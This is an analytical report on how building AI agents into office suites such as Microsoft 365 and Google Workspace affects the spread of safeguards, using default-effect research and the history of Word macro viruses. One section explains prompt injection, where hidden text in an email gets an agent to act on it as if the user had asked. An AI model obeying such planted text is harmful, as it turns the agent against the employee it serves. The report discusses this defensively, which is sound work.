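# How Building AI Agents into Dominant Work Software Affects the Adoption of Safeguards

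## What does it mean to bundle an agent into a work suite, and what counts as safety practice?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending mail or editing files, with limited human direction. In 2025 and 2026 Microsoft, Google and other sellers of office software built agents into programs that organisations already used, so a firm can now have agents without choosing them. Other firms, and many employees acting on their own, choose an agent and set it up themselves. The two routes may lead to different safety practices. A firm that didn't choose its agent may receive the vendor's safeguards along with it, or may not notice that it needs any.

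A hypothetical employee works at a firm that subscribes to Microsoft 365 but has never paid for a licence for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Early in 2026, the Copilot chat panel in Outlook, her email program, starts answering questions about her whole inbox, calendar and meetings, where before it worked with one email thread at a time. In the spring, Word and Excel offer her an "Agent Mode" that writes and revises documents as she works, using the web and any files she points it to. Her firm asked for neither change. Both are real, and Microsoft (2025) announced them to its customers' administrators in November 2025, adding that "No admin action is required". Notices like this one are good evidence of what arrived and when, but they don't show whether anyone used it or what precautions a firm took.

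Users with a paid licence can also have Copilot archive, delete or move emails and create inbox rules, according to Microsoft. The IT firm itelio reported in *Email triage with pin, flag, archive, and mark read* that Microsoft had scheduled archiving, pinning, flagging and marking emails as read for release between December 2025 and February 2026. In March 2026, Microsoft announced in *Copilot in Outlook* (Vargas, 2026) that Copilot could also follow standing instructions to accept or decline meetings, such as always accepting invitations from the user's manager.

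### Agents, suites and who decides

Vendors use the word "agent" loosely. Microsoft applies it to customised versions of Copilot that combine instructions, knowledge and skills, which could describe a tool that only looks things up. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses a stricter definition. To qualify, a product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change its surroundings and handle vague instructions. In practice, it had to be able to use tools at least three times in a row without step-by-step direction, and to write to a computer as well as read from it.

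By that standard, a chat panel that answers questions about an inbox is an assistant, and software that declines meetings unprompted comes closer to an agent. Semafor's *Gmail gets Gemini, but falls short of true agentic AI* made the same distinction. A setting can move a product from one category to the other. itelio's *Use Copilot in Outlook to manage your inbox* describes an April 2026 preview outside the EU in which Copilot in Outlook opened in a mode that could act on the inbox, and users who wanted only conversation had to switch back. Assistants that can only read are also relevant, because reading is enough to expose confidential files.

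A suite is a set of work applications sold together, such as Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. Each subscribing organisation has a tenant, which is its separate account and data in the vendor's cloud. It also has an administrator, who sets what the tenant's users and agents may do. A bundled agent comes as part of a suite the organisation already uses. A standalone agent is one that an organisation or employee chooses and sets up separately.

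A paid product can still be bundled. Microsoft lists basic Copilot Chat at no extra cost with most of its business licences and sells the fuller Copilot as an add-on. A little over 30 million people, about 6.75% of Microsoft 365's users, have the paid version, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (2026). Any Copilot the other users have came with their subscription. The paid version is bundled too, because once a firm buys it, new powers such as the mailbox actions keep arriving without a further decision.

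ChatGPT and Claude are borderline cases when employees use a connector to let them search files in their company's work suite. They are standalone agents, since somebody chose them, but the suite's protections still partly apply. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that neither Copilot nor these connectors can access files that an administrator has moved to Microsoft's archive.

A suite can also include another company's model. According to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026), Microsoft is due to enable Anthropic's Claude in Copilot on 9 December 2026 for British, EU and EFTA tenants that have made no choice about it. This is bundling, whoever built the model, because the organisation gets the model without having to opt in.

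Agent builders, the platforms businesses buy to make their own agents, are harder to classify. An agent made this way is standalone because someone decided to build it, even when the same vendor sells the builder and the suite. It may still be connected to the suite by default. According to Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*, Workspace users can use agents from Google's separate business platform unless an administrator objects. Published counts of agents seldom make these distinctions. Staufer and colleagues sorted their 30 products by how people operate them (12 chat applications, 5 browser agents, 13 business platforms), so their categories don't show how each product reached the organisation.

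### Four ways to ship a feature

A vendor can ship a feature turned on with no way to remove it, turned on with an opt-out, or turned off with an opt-in, or it can leave the feature out until the customer buys it.

Bundling that makes an agent impossible to remove is rare, though Microsoft has come close. Microsoft states that administrators have been unable to unpin Copilot Chat from the Copilot app's menu since 28 January 2026, but they can still block the app itself. According to Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), two research and data-analysis tools, Researcher and Analyst, stay available to licence holders after an administrator turns agents off, and the administrator has to block them individually. An opt-out can also be hard to find. In *How to disable Copilot in Microsoft 365 for an organization?*, Bereket (2026) described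 making five changes to remove Copilot from a firm's Word and Excel, seeing no effect, and discovering about a day later that they had worked. This is one person's account on a user forum, but he was the administrator.

Vendors commonly turn AI features on by default and let customers opt out. Google does this with its Gemini features across Workspace, and Microsoft installs the Copilot app on Windows computers that already have its office programs unless administrators decline, except in the European Economic Area (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft Scout, an always-on personal agent that runs on the employee's own computer, is off until an administrator enables it and signs a statement about data leaving Microsoft 365, according to Empowering.Cloud's *Microsoft 365 Change Digest* (2026). Copilot Cowork, an agent for long tasks with many steps, requires a Copilot licence and usage-based billing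 on top, according to itelio's *Copilot Cowork generally available today*. Customers may also have to turn it on after buying it, since inforcer's *Copilot Cowork just went GA* (2026) described it as off by default on its general release in June.

A vendor can switch on a bundled agent without the customer doing anything. Copilot's agent in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, was off for every site until an administrator opted in, but Microsoft planned to turn it on by default for all sites from mid-June 2026, according to Topedia's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites* (2026). Defaults can also vary by region. Gmail's "smart features" were off by default for organisations in Europe and Japan, according to Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*.

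All of this concerns the capability default, which is whether the agent feature is on or off before anyone changes a setting. The safeguard default is the equivalent for a protective measure, and vendors set the two independently. Some safeguards are unavailable until the customer pays for them. Google offers the switches that turn Gemini off in individual Workspace programs only in certain editions, and Office 365 for IT Pros points out that a tenant needs at least one paid Copilot licence to get a set of tools for cleaning up file access.

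Combining the two defaults gives four possibilities. Three of the examples below come from Microsoft's products, and the shared mailbox is invented. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* described the approval step for the preview version of Cowork.

| | Safeguard on by default | Safeguard off by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability on by default** | Copilot deletes or moves mail for a licensed user, and asks for confirmation if a command affects more than five emails | Copilot draws on any site the employee can open, until an administrator restricts the sensitive ones |
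| **Capability off by default** | Cowork waits for an administrator to enable it, then asks the user to approve its actions | A firm connects a newly bought agent to a shared mailbox, and logging starts only if someone sets it up |

Doing nothing has very different results in these four cells. It leaves a firm with no agent and no exposure if the capability is off, but with an agent running unprotected if the capability is on and the safeguard is off.

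### The safeguards, and two things they guard against

Safety practice is what an organisation does to limit harm from agents. Governments have begun to treat it as a separate task. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly published guidance on adopting agents carefully (CISA, 2026). Eight practices matter for comparing bundled and standalone agents.

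- An inventory lists the agents in use and who answers for each, so that none runs unnoticed.
- Agent identity gives an agent its own account, which keeps people from mistaking its actions for an employee's.
- Limited permissions confine an agent to the files and tools its task needs and so cap the damage from an error.
- Human approval holds back a consequential step until a person agrees, which stops mistakes that nobody can undo.
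- Logging records what an agent did. Without it a firm may never learn how something went wrong.
- Data labels mark files as confidential so that rules can keep agents away from them, which prevents leaks.
- Testing on harmless material brings faults to light before customers meet them.
- Incident response settles in advance who shuts an agent down and repairs the damage, so that a small failure stays small.

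A vendor can supply part of this ready-made. Microsoft's release notes of 4 November (Microsoft, 2026) list a new report that counts active agents and their users, and groups agents by whether employees, the organisation, Microsoft or its partners built them. This provides most of an inventory, but the firm still has to decide who is responsible for each agent. Buyers have less to start from when testing agents. Only four of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

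Prompt injection, one of two hazards that explain much of the list, is text hidden in a document, email or web page that an agent mistakes for instructions. When an employee asks an agent to summarise her mail, it receives her request and the emails together as text. If a stranger's email contains a sentence addressed to the agent, a person would find it odd and ignore it, but the agent may act on it as though the employee had written it. The danger grows with what the agent can do, so limited permissions and human approval help even when nobody has spotted the hidden text.

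Oversharing, which can expose data without an attacker, means that more employees can open a file than its owner intended, usually because somebody once shared a folder too widely and forgot. For years this did little harm because nobody knew where to look. But Office 365 for IT Pros warns that Copilot is very good at finding anything the signed-in user can access, including sites the user has forgotten about. An employee who asks an innocent question about pay might get an answer drawn from a salary spreadsheet that they already had permission to open. The remedies are routine, such as closing old shares and labelling files. Blocking the agent in one program may not be enough. According to Google, a user in Gmail can still ask Gemini about a file in Drive, Google's file store, even when Gemini is turned off for Drive.

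### What "faster" and "slower" mean

Security specialists already have terms for measuring safeguards. The *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes whether an organisation has implemented a control from how effective and efficient the control is and how it affects the business. One useful measure it gives as an example is the average time an organisation takes to fix a known weakness. Four similar measures suit agents.

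Coverage is the share of agents in use to which a given safeguard applies. Each safeguard needs its own figure, because a firm may log all its agents but test hardly any. The figure also depends on an accurate count of agents. The count leaves out shadow AI, the tools that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge, which makes coverage look higher than it is.

Delay is the time between an agent's arrival and the arrival of its safeguards. Scout became available in preview in June 2026, and ChangePilot lists March 2027 for the general release of Microsoft's data-loss rules for agents that run on local computers. If those rules cover Scout, the delay is nine months. A cautious firm can wait for the rules before using Scout, because Scout is off until someone enables it. An agent that was on by default would run without the safeguard for those nine months.

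Quality is how much harm a safeguard prevents where it applies. Outlook's confirmation step has complete coverage because it applies to every typed command, but its quality is middling because a command that deletes five emails goes through without a confirmation question.

Total harm is the damage that all agents in use, protected and unprotected, do over some period. Unlike the other measures, it depends on how many agents there are.

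Bundling speeds up safety practice if organisations with bundled agents reach a given coverage and quality of safeguards sooner after the agents arrive than similar organisations with standalone agents do, and slows it down if they get there later. Speed and total harm are separate measures, and one can easily improve while the other worsens. For example, a ready-made setting that an administrator accepts on the first day eliminates the delay, but it may protect less well than rules that a firm would have spent three months writing for itself.

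Coverage and total harm can part ways too, as some invented figures show. Let *N* be the number of agents, *c* the coverage, and *p* and *q* the yearly chance of an incident for a protected and an unprotected agent. The expected number of incidents in a year is

*N* × [*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*].

If *p* is 1% and *q* is 5%, a firm with 100 standalone agents and 40% coverage should expect 3.4 incidents a year. With 1,000 bundled agents and 90% coverage, the same firm should expect 14. Coverage has more than doubled and the risk from each agent has fallen by more than half, but the firm has about four times as many incidents. It also has ten times as many agents doing useful work, a benefit that the incident count doesn't include.

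## Why would a default change how fast safeguards spread?

A default determines the outcome for everyone who does nothing, which is often most people. The best-known evidence comes from American workplace pensions, where employers keep good records and can change the default for new staff overnight.

### What a pension default changed

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company with a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages. Before 1 April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or telephone the plan's record keeper to join. From that date, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a cautious investment. They could leave the plan or change the rate at any time.

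Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had been in the job for 3 to 15 months. In the earlier group, 37% were saving through the plan, compared with 86% in the later group. The company had dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day, which might have explained the difference. To check, Madrian and Shea compared two groups who had to sign up for themselves, only one of which had waited a year. Participation was almost the same, at 48.7% for those who had waited and 49.4% for those who hadn't.

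Automatic enrolment raised participation most among the people least likely to join on their own. It narrowed the participation gap between the best-paid and worst-paid groups from about 55 percentage points to 15. If software settings work the same way, a protective default should help most at small firms with no security staff.

Automatic enrolment also led some people to save less than they otherwise would have. Of the participants who joined under it, 76% contributed exactly the default 3% of pay, a rate that only 11% of earlier participants had chosen at the same stage. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Much of that fall came from including people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but Madrian and Shea's figures imply that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway at some other rate and settled at 3% because it was the default.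 Because coverage more than doubled, the average contribution across all employees still rose, from roughly 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. An administrator who accepts a vendor's mild safeguard when she would otherwise have written a stricter one is in the same position as that 12%.

Defaults affect how soon people act as well as how many eventually do. A chart in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, tracks participation in a retirement plan among workers who had to enrol themselves. About 25% were in the plan after one month and 55% after two, but participation didn't peak, at 80%, until about month 20. Many of these workers were willing to save but took a long time to enrol. Firms that intend to restrict their agents but haven't yet done so may delay in much the same way.

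Later work has lowered the estimated benefit of automatic enrolment. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, analysed nine pension plans and estimated that it raises saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run, against an earlier figure of 2.2% (quoted in InvestmentNews, *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*). One reason is that employees change jobs and withdraw their money. Another is that only 40% of those whose contributions were due to rise by default accepted the first rise. Similarly, a count of protected agents on launch day could overstate lasting protection, because administrators may add exceptions later. If a vendor tightens its settings in stages, customers may opt out at each stage.

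### Would administrators respond in the same way?

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-in with an opt-out. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effect varied widely. The default clearly raised uptake in 46 datasets, had no significant effect in ten, and lowered uptake in two.

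Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on other choices. They also had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, though this finding is less certain than the average effect because it relies on two trained coders' judgments of each study's design. The ease of sticking with the default made no detectable difference, but the difficulty of opting out varied little across the studies. Opting out can be difficult in office software, as Bereket found when he tried to remove Copilot.

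Defaults probably have a weaker effect on professional administrators, because settings are their job and they answer for the consequences. Administrators may also suspect that a vendor turned something on for its own benefit, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect when people distrusted whoever had set them. Expertise may also weaken the effect. *Does experience eliminate the effect of a default option?* (Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment on environmental economists who were registering for a conference. The web form offered to offset their carbon emissions, and the offer was randomly presented as an opt-in, an opt-out, or a question they had to answer. The default had no significant effect on their choices.

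Those economists had to make only one decision, in their own field, and changing the answer took almost no effort. A suite's administrator has many settings to watch, and the vendor keeps adding more. At a small firm, the administrator may be whoever set up the email accounts. A reasonable guess is that the effect is well below 27 points in a well-staffed IT department and close to the consumer figure at a firm without one, but neither study was designed to observe administrators.

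Defaults can also work against safety. If an agent is switched on by default but its safeguards are not, use of the agent will spread much faster than use of the safeguards, because people tend to leave settings as they are.

### How bundling could bring safeguards sooner

A vendor can protect every customer with one change. If it adds a confirmation step before an agent deletes mail, a bakery with six employees gets the step at the same time as a bank. With standalone agents, each firm has to learn of the danger, choose a remedy and set it up. Vendors have already used such changes to spread multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

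A suite also already has much of what safeguards need, including staff accounts, file permissions, labels on confidential documents and a log of who opened what. A bundled agent can work within all of these from its first day. A firm that brings in a standalone agent has to create an account for it, decide which files it may reach and find somewhere to keep its records. But an agent that relies on existing file permissions can also reach files that were shared too widely.

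A vendor can also spread the cost of a safeguard across all its tenants. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) pointed out that the first copy of a program may cost millions while later copies cost very little, and the same is true of a safeguard. If a filter against prompt injection costs $5 million to build, a vendor with 100,000 tenants spends $50 on each, whereas a small firm would never build one for itself. Security skill is also scarce. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) argued that one operating system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff.

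Anderson also described the economist Hal Varian's proposal for dealing with hijacked computers that flood a website with traffic. The computers' owners had little reason to pay to protect somebody else's website. Varian wanted the network operators that carried the traffic to bear the cost of the attacks, so that they would have a reason to press customers to install defences or to include defences in the subscription. A suite vendor is well placed to do either with safeguards for agents, but it may not have to pay when protection fails, as the operators would have under Varian's proposal.

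### How bundling could hold them back

Anderson's main example of the wrong party paying is cash machine fraud. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system doesn't suffer if it fails.

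The vendor of a bundled agent earns more from licences, usage fees and customer retention when people use it. If the agent shows a salary file to the wrong employee, the customer bears most of the loss. A scandal would also hurt the vendor's sales and reputation, so the vendor has some reason to be careful, but it also profits from releasing products early. Anderson considered the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in markets where an early lead lasts. Sellers of standalone agents face the same pressure, so this argument counts against bundling only to the extent that a suite's customers find it harder to leave.

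Bundled agents can also come into wide use before anyone has made rules for them. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists on Microsoft's dominance of personal computing, said that within days or even hours a new Microsoft product had too many users to be dislodged. The report gave no figures for this, and its publisher was a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft. It also acknowledged that Microsoft had recently begun to delay products for security reasons. Still, a firm can restrict an agent without annoying anyone if nobody has tried it yet, while a month later the same restriction takes a tool away from people who depend on it.

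When a firm buys an AI agent, someone has to approve the purchase and can demand a security review first. An agent that arrives in a routine update doesn't need that approval, so the firm has no natural point at which to review it. How much this matters depends on how employees would otherwise get an agent, because an employee who signs up for a free one on his own also skips the review.

A firm that dislikes the safeguards in one standalone agent can buy another, and the prospect of losing customers pushes sellers to improve. Economists have long argued over whether bundling weakens that pressure. Sceptics held that a dominant firm gains nothing by forcing a second product on its customers. If a customer values a suite at $30, and any competent firm can supply an agent at its cost of $10, the suite's vendor can charge at most $40 for both. After spending $10 on the agent, it is left with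 the $30 it could have charged for the suite alone.

Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, showed that this reasoning assumes rivals can survive at any size. If they have large fixed costs, bundling can take enough of their sales to put them out of business, leaving buyers with fewer choices. For example, a specialist selling a safer agent at $10 a month, with yearly costs of $10 million, needs about 83,000 users to break even. If 200,000 people want an agent and the suite's own version satisfies 150,000 of them, the specialist fails, and the other 50,000 lose a product they would have paid for.

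Nalebuff (2004) similarly found in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* that a company with market power in two products can bundle them to make entry harder for a rival that has only one. In *Competing Against Bundles*, he found that the seller's advantage grows with the number of products in the bundle, and he offered this as part of the explanation for Microsoft Office's success. Once a suite's price includes an agent, a buyer has reason to choose a rival agent for its extra safety only if that safety is worth the rival's full price, even if the two agents would cost the same when sold separately.

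In Whinston's simplest case, bundling is profitable only if the firm can commit to it, for instance by designing the products as one. He also found that a monopolist has no reason to drive out makers of an add-on that is useless without its main product, because better add-ons make the main product more valuable. A vendor might therefore welcome outside agents that work only inside its suite, and gain more from excluding agents that people can also use elsewhere. Whinston found that the overall effect of bundling on welfare is ambiguous.

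Choice also protects buyers only if they can tell which product is safer. Anderson compared security software to a used-car market, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so bad products tend to drive out good ones. The market for agents looks similar now, since few of the agents Staufer and colleagues examined had published safety evaluations. Buyers lose little when a safer rival disappears if they couldn't have identified it as safer.

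### More protection and more harm

Rewriting the earlier formula for expected incidents in terms of harm gives an illustrative model that can compare opt-in safeguards with safeguards that are on by default. With *N* agents and coverage *c* as before, let *h* be the yearly harm from an unprotected agent and *r* the share of that harm that remains after protection. Then

Exposure = *N* × *h* × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *r*].

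All three cases below use invented figures and set *r* at 0.3, so that a safeguard prevents 70% of the harm wherever it applies.

| | Agents (*N*) | Coverage (*c*) | Harm per agent | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone agents | 200 | 20% | 0.86*h* | 172*h* |
| Bundled agents, opt-in safeguards | 2,000 | 30% | 0.79*h* | 1,580*h* |
| Bundled agents, safeguards on by default | 2,000 | 95% | 0.335*h* | 670*h* |

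In the standalone case, 160 unprotected agents contribute 160*h* to total harm and 40 protected ones contribute 12*h*. Bundling with opt-in safeguards improves coverage a little but multiplies total harm by nine. Turning the safeguards on by default cuts the harm per agent to less than half the standalone level, but total harm is still almost four times as high. With safeguards on by default, total harm would fall only if the number of agents stayed below about 2.6 times the standalone number, or roughly 510.

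In the default-on case, even covering all 2,000 agents would leave exposure at 600*h*, well above the standalone case's 172*h*. To reach 172*h* at 95% coverage, the safeguards would have to prevent about 96% of the harm instead of 70%. The comparison also assumes that every agent is equally dangerous. An agent that comes with a suite may get only occasional use, and if its *h* were about a quarter of a standalone agent's, exposure in the two cases would be about equal.

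Delay can cancel the benefit of a good default. If the 2,000 agents arrive in January and their default-on safeguards follow nine months later, exposure for that year is 1,500*h* before the safeguards arrive and about 168*h* afterwards. The total of about 1,668*h* is slightly worse than the 1,580*h* from opt-in safeguards available from the start.

### When one flaw reaches every customer

Customers of a dominant product can all be harmed at once, which an average doesn't show. Geer and colleagues made this case against Windows by comparing it with a monoculture, the farming of a single crop that one disease can destroy. Spare computers help when machines break at random, but not when one attack can reach the spares too. Geer and colleagues cited Nimda and Slammer, two programs that copied themselves rapidly between computers because nearly all their targets had the same weaknesses. Macro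 viruses, which spread through Office documents, also exploited a widely used product.

Suppose that 1,000 firms use the same agent, and that it has a 5% chance each year of a flaw that harms them all. The expected number of victims is 50. If the firms instead divide equally among ten agents, each with its own independent 5% chance, the expected number is still 50. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the yearly results spread around that average, is very different:

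- one product: 1,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 218 firms
- ten products: 100 × √(10 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 69 firms

If all 1,000 firms use one product, no firm is harmed in 95% of years, and every firm is harmed at once in the rest. If they are spread across ten products, some firms are harmed in about 40% of years, but a year in which every firm is harmed is practically impossible. Each firm's own risk is the same in both cases, so concentration matters less to any single firm than to insurers, regulators and the specialists who would have to help all 1,000 firms at once.

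Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, later found three weaknesses in its argument. First, computers with the same software still differ in their networks, settings and other defences, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets. Second, diversity requires money and expertise. Third, a choice of two or three products provides very little diversity. Bradner (2004) had already made this last point about operating systems, doubting that anyone could name more than three realistic options. In the example above, three products would give a standard deviation of about 126 firms, a much smaller improvement than ten products would give.

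The US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. A workshop held for the Air Force distinguished attacks on bad settings, attacks on software flaws, and attacks on mistaken assumptions about which computers to trust. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reported the workshop's conclusion that a single expert configuration defends well against the first kind, while uniform software magnifies the second. The third would need a separate defence, such as a redesigned network. The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with its plan and add artificial diversity, which randomly changes how each copy of a program is arranged in memory, so that an attack written for one copy usually crashes another. Microsoft had already announced such a feature for Windows Vista in 2006, and Geer felt vindicated,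 according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

The findings on settings and on software flaws both apply to agents, with some adjustment. A vendor can choose safe settings for every tenant, but it can't know which employees ought to see a particular salary file, so each firm still has to fix oversharing itself. Prompt injection resembles a software flaw, but rearranging a program's memory won't stop an agent from obeying a sentence in an email. Standalone agents may also be less diverse than they look, because ten products built on the same company's AI model could all obey the same hidden text. The figure of 69 depends on the products failing independently.

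Firms that use the same product share the risk of its flaws, but they may also share the repair. Geer and colleagues noted that when Slammer struck, a patch had existed for six months, but many users hadn't installed it. The vendor of a cloud suite can often repair the service on its own computers without waiting for customers. If the vendor needs two days, and users of ten separate products need 20, the expected damage is 100 firm-days for the single product and 1,000 for the ten. Faster repair helps a lot with faults that do harm gradually, but much less with a leak, because a confidential file that gets out in the first hour can't be made secret again.

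### Observations that would favour each case

The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about what happens after an agent arrives.

| What to observe | If bundling speeds up safety practice | If bundling slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Safeguards apply on arrival, or sooner than at similar firms with standalone agents | Agents are in wide use before firms limit or log them |
| Settings a year later | Most tenants have kept the protective defaults | Administrators have added exceptions, or never turned on opt-in safeguards |
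| Small firms | Their coverage comes close to that of large firms | They fall further behind, because they review fewer updates |
| Response to a flaw | The vendor repairs all tenants before most suffer harm | Many tenants suffer harm before the repair |
| Competition | Suites copy the better safeguards of rival agents | Safer rivals lose customers to the agent already in the suite |

Raw incident counts can't distinguish between them, because they rise with the number of agents. Comparing firms by the kind of agent they use could also mislead. A firm that carefully selects a standalone agent may have had better security to begin with, and a firm where staff install their own agents may have had worse.

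Regional differences in defaults might allow a fairer test. Some features, such as Gmail's smart features, are on by default in one region and off in another, so researchers could compare similar firms in the two regions, much as Madrian and Shea compared employees hired before and after April 1998. The researchers would have to account for differences in privacy law, which may explain the different defaults and may also make firms more careful.

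## What happened when every copy of Office could run macros?

In the mid-1990s, every copy of Microsoft Word could run macros, small programs inside documents that automate chores such as formatting a report. By default, Word let some macros start automatically when a user opened a file. Virus writers began to exploit this in 1995, but Microsoft didn't block macros from the internet by default until 2022. Those 27 years are useful evidence of how safeguards follow a powerful feature in dominant software, but weaker evidence of whether products that customers chose separately would have been safer, because nearly all of the record concerns one suite.

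### How a document infected Word

Word automatically ran macros that had certain names. AutoOpen ran when a user opened a document, and AutoClose ran when the user closed it. CIAC's *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from the US Department of Energy's computer security team, warned that this feature was "enabled by default" and difficult to turn off.

CIAC also described how a virus spread. When a user opened an infected document, its AutoOpen macro copied the virus into normal.dot, a template that Word loads every time it starts. From then on the virus was active in every document on that computer and copied itself into the ones the user saved or closed. A colleague who opened one of those documents infected her own normal.dot. A virus could also take over Word's ordinary commands. If normal.dot contained a macro named FileSave, Word ran it whenever the user chose Save, and no setting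 prevented this.

In December 1994, the researcher Joel McNamara's paper *Document Macro Viruses* described a harmless macro virus, and the paper's own file contained a working copy. Closing the file in Word ran the macro, which announced each step in a box on the screen. Only Word's templates could contain macros, so McNamara's macro saved an ordinary document as a template without changing its name. He urged software makers to have their programs ask users before running an automatic macro, and to leave that prompt on by default. According to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022), McNamara kept his work secret until somebody else released a macro virus in 1995, so software makers may not have heard his advice in time.

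Microsoft provided ways to stop automatic macros, but they were awkward. A user could hold down the Shift key while opening each document. Microsoft's manual for Word developers also gave a command for disabling all five kinds of automatic macro, but according to a November 1994 correction quoted by McNamara, the command disabled only one of them. An administrator who followed the manual would have left AutoOpen enabled.

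### Concept and Melissa

Concept, the virus that led to the publication of McNamara's paper, appeared in the summer of 1995 and soon became the most widespread virus ever, according to *Macro Viruses* (Muttik, 1999). It did very little damage. The first time it ran, it displayed a box containing the digit 1, and after that it copied itself into any document the user saved with Save As.

The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported in September 1995 that Microsoft had unwittingly helped to spread the Concept virus by sending it to hardware makers on a CD-ROM for testing Windows 95. A Microsoft product manager called the virus "a wake-up call", though the company also said that it accounted for less than 0.5% of Word users' calls for help. Virus Bulletin, a trade journal, expected the virus to infect people's existing documents only slowly, because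 it could infect them only when someone chose Save As.

The Concept macro virus still spread widely. NCSA (1997), an American computer security association, surveyed 300 organisations with about 729,000 desktop computers and found that Concept had infected 49% of the sites. Reported incidents rose from about 1,900 a month in the first half of 1996 to about 5,400 a month in January and February 1997. *Big Macro Attack* (Roll, 1997) reports that macro viruses of all kinds made up 80% of virus attacks in the same survey.

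These figures are rough. NCSA put the rate for all viruses in early 1997 at 33 infections a month per 1,000 computers, while a later table reproduced at Stanford University gives 21. Both are well above the 1996 rate of ten. Route Fifty's *Survey* (1998) reported that the organisers of the 1998 survey found some answers could be wrong by as much as 50%.

Melissa, released in 1999, spread much faster because it didn't rely on people to share documents. When a user opened the infected file, which posed as a list of passwords for pornographic websites, the macro emailed it to the first 50 people in the user's address book. The resulting traffic brought some networks to a halt. Gutfleisch, Peiffer and colleagues (2021), in *Microsoft Office Macro Warnings*, cite estimates that Melissa affected more than a million computers at almost 8,000 North American companies and cost nearly half a billion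 dollars. Check Point Research cites a reported cost of $1.1 billion, so neither figure is very reliable.

The Melissa virus depended on Word macros being able to operate Outlook. Muttik noted that all the major Office 97 programs shared one macro language, so a virus could cross from one program to another. Customers wanted that integration for their own macros, but it also let an attacker exploit a flaw in how Word handled documents to use the victim's email.

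### Was Word's popularity to blame, or its design?

Lotus 1-2-3, a widely used spreadsheet, had macros before Word's became a problem. Antivirus researchers had discussed the danger of macro viruses since the 1980s, and according to O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, they were puzzled that these viruses never became widespread in Lotus 1-2-3 or the word processor WordPerfect. In the case of Lotus, Muttik attributed this to the design of its macros, which could reach files only through the program's menus, so a user would have seen the infection happen on screen.

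Ami Pro, a less popular word processor, had macros powerful enough for a virus, and somebody wrote one called Green Stripe. The virus had few chances to spread because people seldom exchanged Ami Pro documents, as Krukov (1996) pointed out in *In the Beginning was the Word*. Word documents, by contrast, were a standard way of exchanging information.

Microsoft didn't add macros to PowerPoint until the 1997 version, and the first PowerPoint viruses appeared only after that, according to Muttik. He also thought that a virus that didn't use automatic macros had too little chance of spreading to survive outside a laboratory.

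An epidemic therefore seems to have needed both a feature that could act without the user noticing and a large number of people exchanging files. This matters for the comparison with standalone agents, since a less common product with Word's design would have been safer mainly because few people used it, and would have lost that protection if it became popular. Lotus's design was safer even with many users.

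### How the safeguard default changed

Microsoft's first safeguard was a separate scanning tool that customers had to find, download and install. The first version recognised only the Concept virus. By February 1996 Microsoft had released a second version, which detected any macros in a document as it opened and offered to remove them. IEEE, an engineers' association, passed on a press report that more than half of 300 large corporations had suffered macro virus attacks in January and February of one year, when the tool was already available. The figure doesn't separate firms that had installed the tool from firms that hadn't.

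CIAC hoped that software makers would build a warning and an easy off switch into their next releases, and predicted that this would "make the problem of macro viruses go away very quickly". Microsoft added a warning, first in an update to Word 95 and then in Word 97. The Word 97 warning explained that macros might contain harmful viruses, and the default choice was to disable the macros. Users could turn the warning off permanently.

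CIAC's prediction proved wrong. Route Fifty reported that macro viruses still caused most infections in early 1998 and that the Concept family was the most common. This is surprising because Muttik reported that Word 97 would not convert Concept into its new macro language. Many people were probably still using older versions of Word, and in the 1990s a better default protected only the customers who installed the new version.

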